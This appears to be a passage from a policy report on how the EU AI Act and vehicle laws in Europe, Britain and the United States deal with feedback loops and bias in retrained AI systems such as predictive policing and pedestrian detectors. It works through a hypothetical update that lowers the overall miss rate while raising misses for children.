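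The Act requires a new formal assessment when retraining makes a "substantial modification" to a system, which excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the original assessment. A provider that describes its retraining schedule in advance may therefore release many versions without another assessment, although each version must still meet the requirements. The Commission was still writing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

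### Which systems, and from when

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. As of December 2026, neither clause on feedback loops is binding.

| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals, hiring, university admissions | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
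| Hospital model that is a medical device needing outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Forecast of who will offend, based solely on profiling | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Other forecasts of who will offend | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Forecast of where crime will happen | Probably neither banned nor high-risk | – |
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Left mainly to vehicle law | No fixed date |

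Voice assistants and music recommenders are generally not high-risk, so the two clauses don't cover the loops in which users leave or popular songs crowd out others.

A further exemption covers systems already on the market or in use when the duties start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could argue that quarterly retraining changes only the numbers inside the model, not its design. Neither the amended article nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining. This argument is less useful to public authorities, because high-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

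### Forecasts about people and forecasts about places

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban would cover a score that rates a man as a likely burglar because of his age, nationality and address, but not a tool that helps a detective weigh verifiable facts already linking a suspect to a burglary.

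The ban is based on the presumption of innocence. Under the Act's recitals, people should be judged on what they have done, not on what a model predicts from their characteristics. A forecast that ranks squares on a map is not about any particular person, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices place such forecasts outside the ban in principle. The ban could apply if police used a square's score to rate the people who live there.

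This distinction protects individuals from one kind of accusation but does little about feedback. The runaway loop in Ensign and colleagues' urn model requires only patrols and the crimes that officers discover, not personal data. The duties in Articles 10 and 15 probably don't help either, because the Act's list of high-risk police systems covers tools for assessing individuals and evidence, not maps of predicted crime. Residents of a heavily patrolled area would have to rely on other law, such as rules against discrimination. Lawmakers can also ban forecasts about places directly, as Santa Cruz, California, did in 2020.

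### Why the Act leaves cars to vehicle law

EU law requires *type approval* for cars, which means that an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell cars built to it. The AI Act lists the type-approval laws in Section B of its first annex, and most of the Act does not apply to AI systems in vehicles covered by those laws. A pedestrian detector can therefore be a safety component of a car without its developer having any direct duty under Article 10 or 15.

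Since 27 July 2026, the Act has required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules for vehicles. The amending regulation states that the vehicle laws should incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but sets no deadline. It also moved machinery into Section B, but requires the Commission to ensure that matching safety rules for machinery apply by 2 August 2028.

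According to the regulation's recitals, lawmakers relied on the laws of each sector to avoid overlapping rules, conflicting interpretations and repeated assessments of the same product. While the EU was negotiating the Act, European carmakers similarly argued that type approval already provides independent checks, which a second system would duplicate. This argument is reasonable if the vehicle rules check for the same things as the AI Act. So far, they mostly test whether a vehicle can handle set situations, which reveals little about how often it fails to detect people from different groups.

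Because of the exemption, only a few articles apply to Section B products, and the new permission to use sensitive data for bias checks is not among them. A car developer that wants to compare miss rates by ethnicity or disability would therefore need another legal basis. Comparing children with adults doesn't raise this problem, because age isn't in the specially protected category.

### Automated driving rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

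UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve automated lane keeping, has little to do with pedestrians because it covers roads where they are banned. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles is more relevant, as it requires tests in traffic scenarios, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports on problems once vehicles are in use. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects the vehicle's safety or type approval. As adopted, none of the three sets a maximum miss rate for children or requires manufacturers to search their training images for unlabelled people.

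Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make the roads safer overall. Both aims concern safety in general, so an automated fleet could meet them if it prevented many collisions with adults but hit slightly more children. Ministers may add a principle about particular groups, but the Act doesn't require one. It does require the government to monitor how the vehicles perform and to report each year. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

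In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration relies partly on an order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, including those in which a pedestrian is hit. When the agency relaxed the order in 2025, it said it wanted to remove unnecessary reporting and focus on the information that mattered most for safety. The report's standard fields record that a pedestrian was struck but not the pedestrian's age, though the written description may mention a child. The order does not require companies to report how they selected or labelled their training data.

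A separate US standard does test whether cars brake for children. As issued in 2024, it requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. In one of its tests, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight. The tests in the dark use adult dummies.

### An update that is worse for children

Suppose a manufacturer's pedestrian detector misses 20% of adults and 40% of children in its test images. An update lowers the miss rate for adults to 17% but raises it for children to 45%. If 3% of the pedestrians in the test are children, the overall miss rate falls from 20.6% to 17.8%, so the update looks like an improvement.

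If the AI Act applied directly, Article 10 would be the most likely to expose the problem, because the manufacturer would have to examine its data for biases likely to affect people's safety. But it doesn't specify a comparison by age. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, though a manufacturer might meet that duty by declaring the 17.8%.

Under UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer would have to assess how the update affects safety. The manufacturer would find the problem if it compared results by age, and an auditor who asked for that comparison might find it too, but neither would find it in the overall miss rate.

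A test with a child dummy could reveal that a detector had become very bad at recognising children, but it would probably not reveal the effect of this update. The extra misses might all involve distant children at dusk, and the car could still stop for a dummy at close range in daylight. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, also uses child dummies, but its tests have the same limitation and are not legally required.

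Crash reports would come too late for the first children affected, and even then they might not reveal the change. If collisions rose in proportion to misses, a fleet that had been hitting eight children a year would hit nine. An increase that small could easily be due to chance, and an analyst would have to read the written descriptions to learn that the pedestrians were children.
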